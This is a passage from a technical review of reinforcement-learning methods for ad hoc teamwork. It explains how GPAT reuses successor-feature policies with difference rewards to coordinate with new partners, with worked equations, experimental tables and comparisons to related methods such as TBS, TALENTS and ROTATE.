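Nigam and colleagues give two versions of step 2. The simpler one is for rewards that are weighted counts of events, such as objects collected by colour. The learner already has the successor features $\boldsymbol\psi_k$ from step 1, which predict how many objects of each colour will disappear. The designer now looks for weights that turn the event counts $\boldsymbol\phi$ into difference rewards instead of team rewards, using ordinary least squares:

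$$\mathbf w_k=\arg\min_{\mathbf w}\sum_t\big(D_t-\boldsymbol\phi_t^{\top}\mathbf w\big)^2,\qquad Q^D_k(s,a)=\boldsymbol\psi_k(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf w_k$$

Under the team reward, every colour has a weight of 1 in every team. Here, each source team gets its own weights. Suppose that no two objects disappear in the same step. The best weight for a colour is then the average difference reward over the steps in which somebody collected that colour. If the learner collected $n_L$ of these objects and its partner $n_P$, the weight is roughly

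$$w=\frac{0.75\,n_L+0\cdot n_P}{n_L+n_P}$$

so it is proportional to the learner's share. In one of the foraging experiments, the two source teams collected these numbers of objects per episode, which imply the weights in the last column of each row:

| Source team | Colour | Learner collected | Partner collected | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Orange | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
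| 1 | Yellow | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Red | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Orange | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Yellow | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.03 |

Nearly all the weight is now on the colour that the learner collected itself. In the earlier state with 3 orange and 3 yellow objects, where both policies have the successor features $(0,3,3)$, the red policy is now worth about 0.27 and the orange policy about 2.34.

Ten episodes per policy were enough to fit the weights. This is plausible because there are only three weights to learn, and a source team collects about 15 objects per episode, which gives about 50 examples of each colour over ten episodes. The regression can also use the experience from step 1, in which case it needs no extra episodes.

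With so few weights, the regression is inaccurate when the learner and its partner collect the same colour. Suppose each took half of the orange objects in training, which gives orange a weight of about 0.38. The learner's own part is about 1.5 if two orange objects lie next to it, and about 0 if they lie next to the partner. The regression gives 0.75 in both states, because the successor features count two orange objects either way. The source partners in the table divided the colours almost perfectly, which is the best case for this version. With less specialised partners, a designer could count objects the learner collects and objects its partner collects as separate events.

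An older method, DISSC, splits successor features in a similar way. In *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022) give each agent a vector $\boldsymbol\beta$ with one number between 0 and 1 per feature. They treat $\boldsymbol\psi^{\top}\big((1-\boldsymbol\beta)\odot\mathbf w\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, as the other agents' share of the value, and subtract it from the whole team's value. DISSC learns $\boldsymbol\beta$ by making each agent's value more sensitive to its own actions and less sensitive to those of others. It never computes rewards for actions that nobody took, whereas GPAT fits its weights to such rewards. Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues used the split to train agents within one team and did not apply it to new partners.

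### Learning the values directly

The second version of step 2 works for any team reward. It trains a network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

$$\delta=D+\gamma\,Q_\theta\big(s',\pi_k(s')\big)-Q_\theta(s,a),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

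Suppose the network predicts 1.0 for the learner's move, the move earns a difference reward of 0.75, and the prediction for the next state is 0.6. With $\gamma=0.95$, the target is $0.75+0.57=1.32$. The error $\delta$ is 0.32, so the update raises the prediction.

This version took 2,500 episodes, 250 times as many as the regression, because the network has to learn a value for every state and action. But it can distinguish an orange object beside the learner from one beside its partner.

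The uniform comparison also affects the network in ways that the regression mostly avoids. If the learner walks past an object without taking it, and nobody collects anything in that step, the team reward is 0 but the average over the learner's four moves is 0.25, so its difference reward is −0.25. A policy that crosses a field of yellow objects to reach the orange ones receives this penalty at every step beside an object. The regression has no constant term, so it always predicts 0 when there is no event, and these steps don't affect its weights. Passing a hazard safely gives a positive difference reward, as in the cliff example, so the network would overrate a policy that takes the cliff path.

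Actions the policy never takes pose a further difficulty. In step 3, the learner compares the values of all its actions, but the published procedure gathers the experience for step 2 by following the finished policy. A deterministic policy supplies examples of only one action in each state, so the network has to generalize from other states to cover the rest. The regression largely avoids this problem because it uses successor features from step 1, when the learner took a random action 10% of the time.

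### When ignoring the partners is harmless

The earlier example has 3 orange and 3 yellow objects, a red policy (policy 1), an orange policy (policy 2), and a new partner that takes only yellow. Compared with standing still, policy 1 has a difference-reward value of 0 and policy 2 has a value of 3. Their true values with the new partner are 3 and 6. Both estimates are too low by 3, but this doesn't affect the learner's choice, which depends only on the gap between them.

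The correction also works in the discounted case, where values based on the team reward pointed to the wrong policy:

| | Team-reward value with the source partner | Difference-reward value with the source partner | True value with the new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (red) | 4.48 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Policy 2 (orange) | 4.21 | 1.63 | 4.21 |
| Advantage of policy 2 | −0.27 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The uniform comparison that GPAT uses would shrink the gap by a quarter, to about 1.22, and leave the order unchanged.

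To see when this works, let $O_k$ be the learner's own part under policy $k$ with the source team, and let $O'_k$ and $B'_k$ be its own part and the remainder with the new team. The true advantage of policy 2 is

$$(O'_2+B'_2)-(O'_1+B'_1)=\underbrace{(O_2-O_1)}_{\text{the gap GPAT uses}}+\underbrace{(O'_2-O_2)-(O'_1-O_1)}_{\text{unequal changes in the own parts}}+\underbrace{(B'_2-B'_1)}_{\text{gap in the remainders}}$$

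GPAT estimates the gap correctly if the last two terms are zero or cancel. Both are zero when the own parts change by the same amount with the new partner and the remainder with that partner does not depend on which policy the learner follows. In the example, the new partner collects its 3 yellow objects whichever policy the learner follows, so $B'_1=B'_2=3$. Since step 3 compares actions as well as policies, the same must hold for every action. Errors smaller than the gap do not change the order, so GPAT can still choose correctly when these conditions do not hold exactly.

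If the own parts carry over, comparing policies by their team-reward values assumes that the gap in the remainders will stay at $B_2-B_1$, as it was with the source partners. GPAT uses difference rewards, which leave out the remainders, and so assumes that the gap will be zero. In the undiscounted example, the old gap was $3-6=-3$ and the new gap is 0, so GPAT's assumption is exactly right.

It is a poor guess when the learner gets in its partner's way. Suppose 3 orange and 4 yellow objects remain, and the library has one policy for each colour. Each source partner collected everything its learner left. The new partner again takes only yellow:

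| Policy | Team-reward value with the source partner | Difference-reward value with the source partner | True value with the new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect orange | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Collect yellow | 7 | 4 | 4 |

GPAT sends the learner after the yellow objects, which its partner would have collected anyway. Each yellow object the learner takes counts towards its own part but also removes one from the remainder. The team-reward values are tied, so the correction makes the learner choose the wrong colour where it would otherwise have chosen at random. The learner looks up its values again in every state, however, and switches to orange once fewer than three yellow objects remain. The mistake therefore wastes time, but the team collects fewer objects only if the episode ends too soon.

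The guess is also poor when the learner helps its partner. In the door-and-crumb example, opening the door has a difference-reward value of 0 and taking the crumb has a value of 0.2. GPAT takes the crumb even if the library contains only a policy that opens the door, because step 3 compares all the actions, including those the policy would not choose. The team loses 0.7 if the new partner would have walked through the door, but the crumb is the right choice if the partner ignores doors. In that case, a learner that relied on its team-reward values would have opened the door without any benefit.

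Rewarding preparatory steps makes this less of a problem. Nigam and colleagues also use a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup. The team earns 3 for each onion or tomato put in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish, 5 for picking up the soup and 20 for delivering it. A learner that adds an onion still gets credit for it when its partner delivers the soup, but gets none of the 20 for the delivery.

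### Errors that remain

Dropping the remainder does not adjust the agent's own part of the value to the new partner. Nigam and colleagues state that GPAT's values still describe the source teams, so GPAT lacks the guarantee that their 2023 method had from its episodes with the new team.

The maximum in step 3 makes the remaining errors worse, because it can select an action whose value is overestimated. Suppose one policy is truly worth 3 and its estimate is exact. Another is truly worth 2.5, and its estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The worse policy then looks better 31% of the time. With five such worse policies and independent errors, at least one looks better 84% of the time. A larger library therefore gives the learner more skills to draw on, but can also make it more likely to choose an overestimated policy.

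A change of partner can cause systematic errors that favour particular policies. For example, a learner that trained beside a slow partner collected most of the objects itself, so its policy has high difference-reward values. Choosing the policy with the highest value then favours it in every new team, even one where a quick partner would reach the objects first.

*Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) describes the theoretical analysis of GPAT as ongoing work and proposes an extension to address the outdated values. The learner would train successor features $\boldsymbol\psi(s,a,\mathbf z)$ that take a description $\mathbf z$ of the partner's policy as an extra input. In a new team, it would infer $\mathbf z$ using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what goals would explain the partner's behaviour. The successor features would then change with the partner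 instead of staying fixed at their source-team values. The learner would need some experience with the new team, so coordination would no longer be zero-shot, and the method would work only if the network generalises to partners unlike those in training.

### Requirements and costs

Most of GPAT's requirements apply before the learner meets its new team. Step 2 needs the full state, the source partners' actions, and a reward that the designer can recompute for actions the learner did not take. If the learner has four moves, this takes up to four reward evaluations per step. In step 3, the learner needs only the current state, not its new partner's actions or any reward, so the method can be used where nobody scores the team after deployment.

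Training the library takes far more experience than re-evaluating it. In the main experiments, Nigam and colleagues trained each policy for 2.5 million steps, so a library of two took 5 million. They trained these policies using Q-learning with successor features, and used PPO, the single-agent method on which MAPPO builds, for the general version. The regression version also needs a designer to choose the events, although they note that these could be learned too.

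All partners must follow fixed policies. If a source partner kept learning during step 1, the successor features would mix its earlier and later behaviour. If the new partner adapts to the learner, what it collects will depend on the learner's behaviour, so the remainder will differ between policies.

Nigam and colleagues also assume that the team reward is never negative, and note that a designer can ensure this by adding a constant to any bounded reward. The constant appears in both terms of the difference reward and cancels, so it does not affect steps 2 and 3. In step 1 it is harmless only if all episodes have the same length or never end. Otherwise, adding the constant at every step rewards the learner for making episodes last longer.

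Finally, the learner must see the whole state. In the foraging task, its preference for orange depends on seeing that the red objects are gone. A learner that saw only nearby cells would have to remember which objects it had passed and guess which ones its partner had taken since, and that guess would again depend on how its old partners behaved.

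## When the correction helps and when it hurts

GPAT chooses among a learner's old policies by their difference-reward values. No proof guarantees that this leads to better choices with a new partner, so the evidence is experimental. Nigam and colleagues tested GPAT in three simulated tasks. Foraging was the only task where they also ran the same method on team-reward values, and only that comparison isolates the effect of difference rewards.

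### Three foraging experiments

The grid has 8 by 8 cells and about five objects of each colour, with the colours in separate quadrants. In each experiment, the learner trained with two source partners in turn, which gave it a library of two policies. It then met one new partner:

| Experiment | Policy 1 collects | Policy 2 collects | New partner collects | Left for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
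| 1 | Orange and yellow | Red and yellow | Yellow | Red and orange |
| 2 | Red | Orange | Yellow | Red and orange |
| 3 | Red | Orange | Red and some orange | Yellow and some orange |

Nigam and colleagues compared GPAT with four other learners. The "oracle" trained from scratch with the new partner, so its return shows roughly what is achievable. The "robust" learner is a single policy trained with both source partners in random alternation, for as many steps as the whole library took. PLASTIC is one of the earlier methods that infer the partner's type, but here the researchers skipped the inference and used whichever library policy did best with the new partner. MESH mixes the library's policies, here with equal weights.

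The table gives each learner's return as a percentage of the oracle's, which was about 8.1 in every experiment. The returns are averages over the middle half of the results:

| Learner | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAT, one fitted weight per colour | 95.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| GPAT, values learned directly | 89.8 | 92.7 | 77.6 |
| Same method with team-reward values | 87.4 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
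| PLASTIC (best single policy) | 79.6 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Robust | 74.2 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| MESH | 57.5 | 67.9 | 73.3 |

In the first two experiments, the fitted version of GPAT beat every learner except the oracle. Part of that success comes from switching between policies, which the learner can also do with team-reward values. In experiment 1, switching with team-reward values scored 7.8 points more than the best single policy, and difference rewards added another 8.5. In experiment 2, the two gains were 4.9 and 12.5 points. In both experiments, difference rewards removed about two thirds of the shortfall from the oracle that remained after switching with team-reward values.

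In experiment 3, switching between policies using values based on the team reward did no better than the best single policy. Using difference rewards instead lowered the score by 7.0 points and increased the shortfall from the oracle by 30%.

### Better switching and smaller errors

Nigam and colleagues also recorded how often the learner used each policy:

| Values used | Experiment 1: policy 1 / policy 2 | Experiment 2: policy 1 / policy 2 | Experiment 3: policy 1 / policy 2 |
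|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards, fitted weights | 56.5% / 43.5% | 50.1% / 49.9% | 10.0% / 90.0% |
| Team rewards | 34.7% / 65.3% | 72.4% / 27.6% | 22.6% / 77.4% |

In experiments 1 and 2, the learner needs one policy for the red objects and the other for the orange ones, so it should use them about equally. It did so with difference rewards, but relied heavily on one policy with team rewards. The learner also has to use each policy at the right time. MESH had the lowest score in both experiments because it gives both policies equal weight at every step.

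In experiment 2, the learner should switch from the red policy to the orange policy once the red objects are gone. On a scale where each method's highest value is 1, the team-reward values in that state are 0.72 for the red policy and 0.32 for the orange policy. The difference-reward values are 0.30 and 0.56, so only the learner with difference rewards switches.

The researchers also mapped the value of every cell the learner might occupy, with the partner fixed in one corner. The team-reward values differed from the oracle's by 32.0% on average, and the difference-reward values by 18.1%. Many of the team-reward errors were overestimates near yellow objects. The map covers only one starting state, but it agrees with the returns and shows that sizeable errors remain after the correction.

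The correction helped in experiment 1 even though it could not make the learner leave yellow objects alone. The learner had collected nearly all the yellow objects alongside both source partners, so the implied weight for yellow is about 0.75 under both policies. With the new partner, the value estimates for both policies are therefore too high for yellow by a similar amount, and much of this error cancels when the learner compares them. The correction removes the errors that don't cancel, because it stops crediting policy 1 with the red objects its old partner collected and policy 2 with the orange ones.

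### When nobody has learned to collect yellow

Experiments 2 and 3 use the same source teams, so only the new partner differs. PLASTIC and the robust learner scored almost the same in both. The fitted version of GPAT fell by 25 points and came last of the four methods, behind MESH.

Nigam and colleagues describe the library in experiment 3 as having no useful skills, which is slightly too harsh. The oracle collected 4.7 yellow and 2.2 orange objects per episode, so the orange policy covers nearly a third of what the learner should do. They infer that GPAT sometimes picked the worse policy, since it could have matched PLASTIC by always following the better one. They attribute this to values that are out of date for the new partner.

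The usage figures suggest this is not the main cause. The red policy is presumably the worse one, because the new partner takes nearly all the red objects. GPAT used it less often with difference rewards (10.0% of the time) than with team rewards (22.6%), but still scored 7 points lower.

A better explanation is that GPAT chose the right policy but the wrong moves. Each library policy originally ranked its moves by team reward, in which a yellow object counts for 1. PLASTIC keeps that ranking, so its learner can still go after yellow objects. GPAT keeps the policy's successor features but ranks the moves with the fitted weights. The objects collected in training imply weights of 0.75 for orange and 0.03 for yellow under the orange policy, so one orange object counts for as much as 25 yellow ones. The learner therefore competes with its partner for orange objects and neglects the yellow ones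 that no other agent pursues.

With team rewards, the learner overrates yellow objects. In experiment 2, this attracts it to places where it isn't needed. In experiment 3, the same mistake may lead it to the objects that its new partner leaves behind. The correction removes the overestimate in both cases.

If only yellow objects remain and the successor features are exact, a low weight on yellow doesn't change how the learner ranks its moves, because multiplying all of a policy's values by 0.03 leaves them in the same order. But learned successor features contain errors, and a low weight makes it easier for those errors to change the ranking. Suppose that stepping onto a yellow object raises the predicted discounted count of yellow objects by 0.2. This move leads by 0.2 in value if the weight on yellow is 1, but by only 0.006 if the weight is 0.03. With a weight of 0.75 on orange, an error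 of 0.01 in the predicted count of orange objects is then enough to cancel the lead, because $0.01\times0.75=0.0075$.

The fitted weight for yellow could even be negative. The estimate of 0.03 assumes that the learner's difference reward is 0 whenever its partner collects something. But if the learner is passing another object at the time, the uniform comparison makes its difference reward $1-1.25=-0.25$. Under the orange policy, the learner took 0.2 yellow objects per episode, which adds $0.2\times0.75=0.15$ to the sum that determines the weight. The partner took 4.8. If the learner was passing another object during more than about one in eight of those pickups, or 0.6 per episode, the sum, and so the weight, would be negative. The learner would then favour moves that leave yellow objects on the grid for longer. Anyone can check the weights by running the code that Nigam and colleagues have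 published.

The version of GPAT that learns values directly, without a weight per colour, scored 77.6% in experiment 3, slightly more than the team-reward version. This fits the explanation above, but Nigam and colleagues also suggest that the directly learned values give a noisier policy, and that noise may help when the library lacks the right skill. This result is not enough to choose between the two explanations, partly because the researchers trained this version's policies with a different algorithm. A cleaner test would repeat experiment 3 with only the weight for yellow raised.

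Averaged over the three experiments, both versions of GPAT scored 86.7% of the oracle's return, compared with 82.0% for team-reward values. The direct version did worse when the library had the right skills, but it avoided the loss in experiment 3. However, it needs far more episodes to learn its values.

### Predators, cooks and two robots

In the predator–prey task, three predators hunt four prey on a 13-by-13 grid. One predator can catch an easy prey, but a hard one takes two predators. The learner had one policy for catching the two prey on the right and another for the two on the left. With its new partners, it had to catch one prey from each side. GPAT reached 86.5% of the oracle's return, compared with 82.3% for PLASTIC, 81.5% for the robust learner and 61.6% for MESH.

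GPAT leads PLASTIC by 4.2 points in predator–prey. In the first two foraging experiments, switching between policies with team-reward values was enough for a lead of 4.9 to 7.8 points. Switching alone could therefore explain the whole predator–prey lead, and without an ablation we can't tell whether difference rewards added anything.

The differences were much larger in Overcooked. A soup needs an onion and a tomato, and the learner had one policy that adds tomatoes and one that adds onions. Its new partner preferred to handle the dishes, so the learner had to add both ingredients:

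| Learner | Return | Share of the oracle's return |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 607.8 | 100% |
| GPAT | 218.1 | 35.9% |
| Robust | 33.1 | 5.4% |
| PLASTIC | 9.7 | 1.6% |
| MESH | 0.0 | 0% |

A complete soup earns 34 points in total, so the oracle's return equals the reward for about 18 soups, GPAT's for about six and the robust learner's for one. PLASTIC was bound to do poorly because neither of its policies adds both ingredients. The robust learner's failure is more surprising, since it had trained on both jobs and performed well with both source partners. With the new partner it rarely added either ingredient, and Nigam and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to the source partners.

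GPAT's result shows that combining old skills can help a great deal, but again no run used team-reward values. GPAT also fell far short of the oracle. Nigam and colleagues suggest that this is because the cooks must complete the steps in the right order. Difference rewards may also contribute, because they give the learner no credit for a delivery that its partner makes.

The researchers also ran GPAT on two small wheeled robots in a 12-by-12-foot arena, with a motion-capture system tracking their positions. The learner's robot collected the red and orange objects and its partner's robot collected the yellow ones, as intended. This shows that GPAT can control real robots when it has accurate positions, but the researchers did not compare it with another method in this test.

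The evidence for difference rewards with new partners comes from three pairings in one foraging task. Each library held two policies, from two source teams. The partners were scripted or trained programs with fixed preferences. The narrow confidence intervals, about 0.02 on a return of 7, come from repeated episodes with the same kind of partner, so they do not measure how results would vary across partners. The task also suits the correction, because the colours are in separate places and the partners mostly keep to their own colour. The result could be quite different in a task where the learner often helps or obstructs its partner.

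### Working out what the partner is doing

GPAT uses only the current state, which is not always enough. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a signalling game that shows this. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, or bails out for 0. Alice's number then becomes known. Each pair that trains together invents its own code.

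Suppose Bob has a library of policies for different codes and meets a new Alice. Each policy's value estimate is high for its own reading of the signal, because that reading was right with its source partner. Difference rewards don't change this, since the guess was entirely Bob's contribution. So Bob would always guess, and if the codes are unrelated, he would lose half a point per round on average. To do better, he has to use the earlier rounds to work out which code Alice is using.

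Ni and colleagues built TBS for this kind of problem. It groups training partners by how well they work with each other's teammates, and trains one specialist policy for each group. Networks then predict the new partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the learner uses the specialist for the group whose predictions fit best. With a pool of ten training partners, TBS matched or beat a single policy trained on the whole pool in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the agents saw only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, enlarging the pool from 5 to 75 partners helped TBS more than the single policy.

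TBS needs training examples labelled with intentions, and the main experiments used 44 kinds of intention. It also starts each episode with a randomly chosen specialist, because it has no observations of the partner yet. A wrong first choice may be serious in a short episode, though it matters little in a long one.

Partners can also change their approach partway through. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, which keeps a weight for each of $K$ partner strategies and updates it at every step. If strategy $c$ gave the partner's actual action a probability of $p_c$, the update is

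$$\tilde w_c=\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\,\eta}},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $\eta$ controls how strongly each action counts, and $\alpha$ shares a little weight among all the strategies. The learner then uses the policy it learned for the strategy with the most weight.

The shared weight lets the learner adapt quickly when its partner switches strategies. For example, suppose there are two strategies, $\eta=1$, and the right strategy always gives the partner's action three times the probability that the wrong one does. Without sharing, 100 steps with one strategy make the odds $3^{100}$ to 1, and after the partner switches, the learner needs another 100 steps to bring them back to even. With $\alpha=0.02$, no weight can fall below 0.01, so the odds stay under 100 to 1 and five steps are enough. In a test where a different partner took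 over halfway through the episode, a version of TALENTS without this sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

In a study with 119 participants, teams of one person and one agent scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of two other trained agents. With simulated partners, TALENTS did best in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, where each cook depends on the other for every soup, a simpler policy trained on the same population did better. Training took about a day on a server with five graphics cards, plus four to six hours for the model of partner strategies. TALENTS works only with partners that resemble those in its training data, so it too can fail when a partner leaves the learner with an unfamiliar task.

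Nigam has proposed successor features that take a description of the partner as an extra input, which would combine this kind of inference with GPAT's library. The learner would take the highest value over both moves and partner descriptions. If every description stayed possible, it would in effect assume the most helpful partner it can represent, so the method depends on using experience with the new team to narrow the descriptions down. Nigam has not yet published results for it.

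### Training with more kinds of partner

The robust learner in GPAT's experiments trained with only two partners, so its scores say little about what varied training can do. Newer methods generate partners automatically. In *ROTATE* (2025), Wang, Nativi and colleagues train each new partner to expose a weakness in the learner. They measure the weakness as regret, the gap between the return the partner could achieve with an ideal teammate and the return it achieves with the learner:

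$$\text{regret}=V(\text{partner},\text{ideal teammate})-V(\text{partner},\text{learner})$$

A partner can also increase this gap by behaving uselessly in situations that only the learner brings about, which teaches the learner nothing. ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for working well with an ideal teammate from the situations it reaches with the learner. In a small game with an action that ruins the result for both players, partners trained only for regret from the start of the game almost always chose this action in over a third of the possible situations, whereas ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

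Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE on one foraging task and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task. It had the highest average score on every task except one kitchen, where each cook can make soup alone, so coordination matters less. This is a much broader test than GPAT has had, but ROTATE takes a lot of compute because every round trains a new partner and its ideal teammate from scratch.

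Another way to create varied partners is to penalise them for entering chosen states, so they have to find other ways to do the task. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* with four agents that had to reach four different goals. Agents trained in separate runs of the method scored 957 together, close to the 982 they scored with copies of themselves. The next best method scored 236. However, each method's agents played only with others trained by the same method, so the scores of 957 and 236 involve different partners.

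*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2021) describes GPL, which uses a graph network to estimate action values for teams whose agents may join or leave during a task. These values include the worth of teammates' actions, so the learner can discover that an action is useful before succeeding at it itself. In a defence game where shooting the attackers is difficult, the comparison methods learned the value of shooting only from the learner's own successful shots. GPAT has a similar limitation with yellow objects, because excluding the partners' collections from the learner's values also removes the evidence that those objects are worth collecting.

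Off-team learning, developed for the card game Hanabi, deals with unfamiliar situations more directly by training the learner on situations that other teams tend to bring about. Fewer situations are then new to the learner when its partner changes. This method could complement GPAT, whose values are least reliable in states that the source teams rarely reached.

These approaches differ mainly in when they need information about partners:

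| Approach | Needed before the new team forms | Needed with the new team | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAT | A few source teams, and rewards for actions the learner did not take | The current state | Neglecting jobs the learner never did in training |
| TBS | A pool of partners and labelled intentions | Some of the partner's behaviour | Starting with the wrong specialist |
| TALENTS | Recorded play from a varied population | The partner's actions at each step | Partners unlike those in the recordings |
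| ROTATE | Many rounds of partner generation | The history of play | High training cost |
| GPL | Training with teams whose members change | The state and the teammates present | Teammates unlike those in training |
| Partner-conditioned successor features | Training with a range of partners | Enough play to infer the partner's policy | No published results yet |

GPAT suits a designer who has a few partners for training and can't observe the new partner before acting. If the learner can watch its partner even briefly, inference can resolve conflicts between conventions that GPAT cannot.

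### Checks before using the correction

1. List the jobs that new partners might leave undone, and check that the learner did each of them with at least one source team. If a job is missing, train another policy with a partner that leaves it to the learner. In foraging, this would take 2.5 million more steps.

2. Look at the fitted weights. If an event has a weight near zero under every policy, the learner is likely to neglect it. A negative weight means that it may avoid the event. When the learner and its partner do the same kind of job, count their events separately or learn the values directly.

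3. Work out whether the learner's actions change what its partner achieves. If much of the reward comes from helping the partner, as with the door, or if the two compete for the same objects, difference-reward values can rank the actions wrongly even when the library has every skill.

4. Hold out one source team at a time. Treat its partner as new, build the library from the remaining teams, and run the learner with difference rewards and with team rewards. The policy that the learner trained with the held-out partner shows what score is achievable, so this test needs no further policy training. It takes at least three source teams, since with two the library would contain only one policy.

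5. Include the best single policy and a policy trained with all the remaining partners in the same test. If switching with team-reward values does equally well, the correction is unnecessary.

6. Estimate how often new partners will leave a job that the learner has never done. In the foraging experiments, the fitted correction gained 10.5 points on average when the library had the right skills and lost 7.0 when it didn't. At those rates, it pays off on average as long as fewer than 60% of new partners are of the unfavourable kind. Three pairings are too few to rely on this figure, so use the gains and losses from the held-out teams instead.

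7. If the learner can practise with its new partner, update the old values instead of guessing how they will change. In the 2023 experiment by Nigam and colleagues, a learner that started from scratch took about 2,500 episodes to overtake one that had updated its old values.
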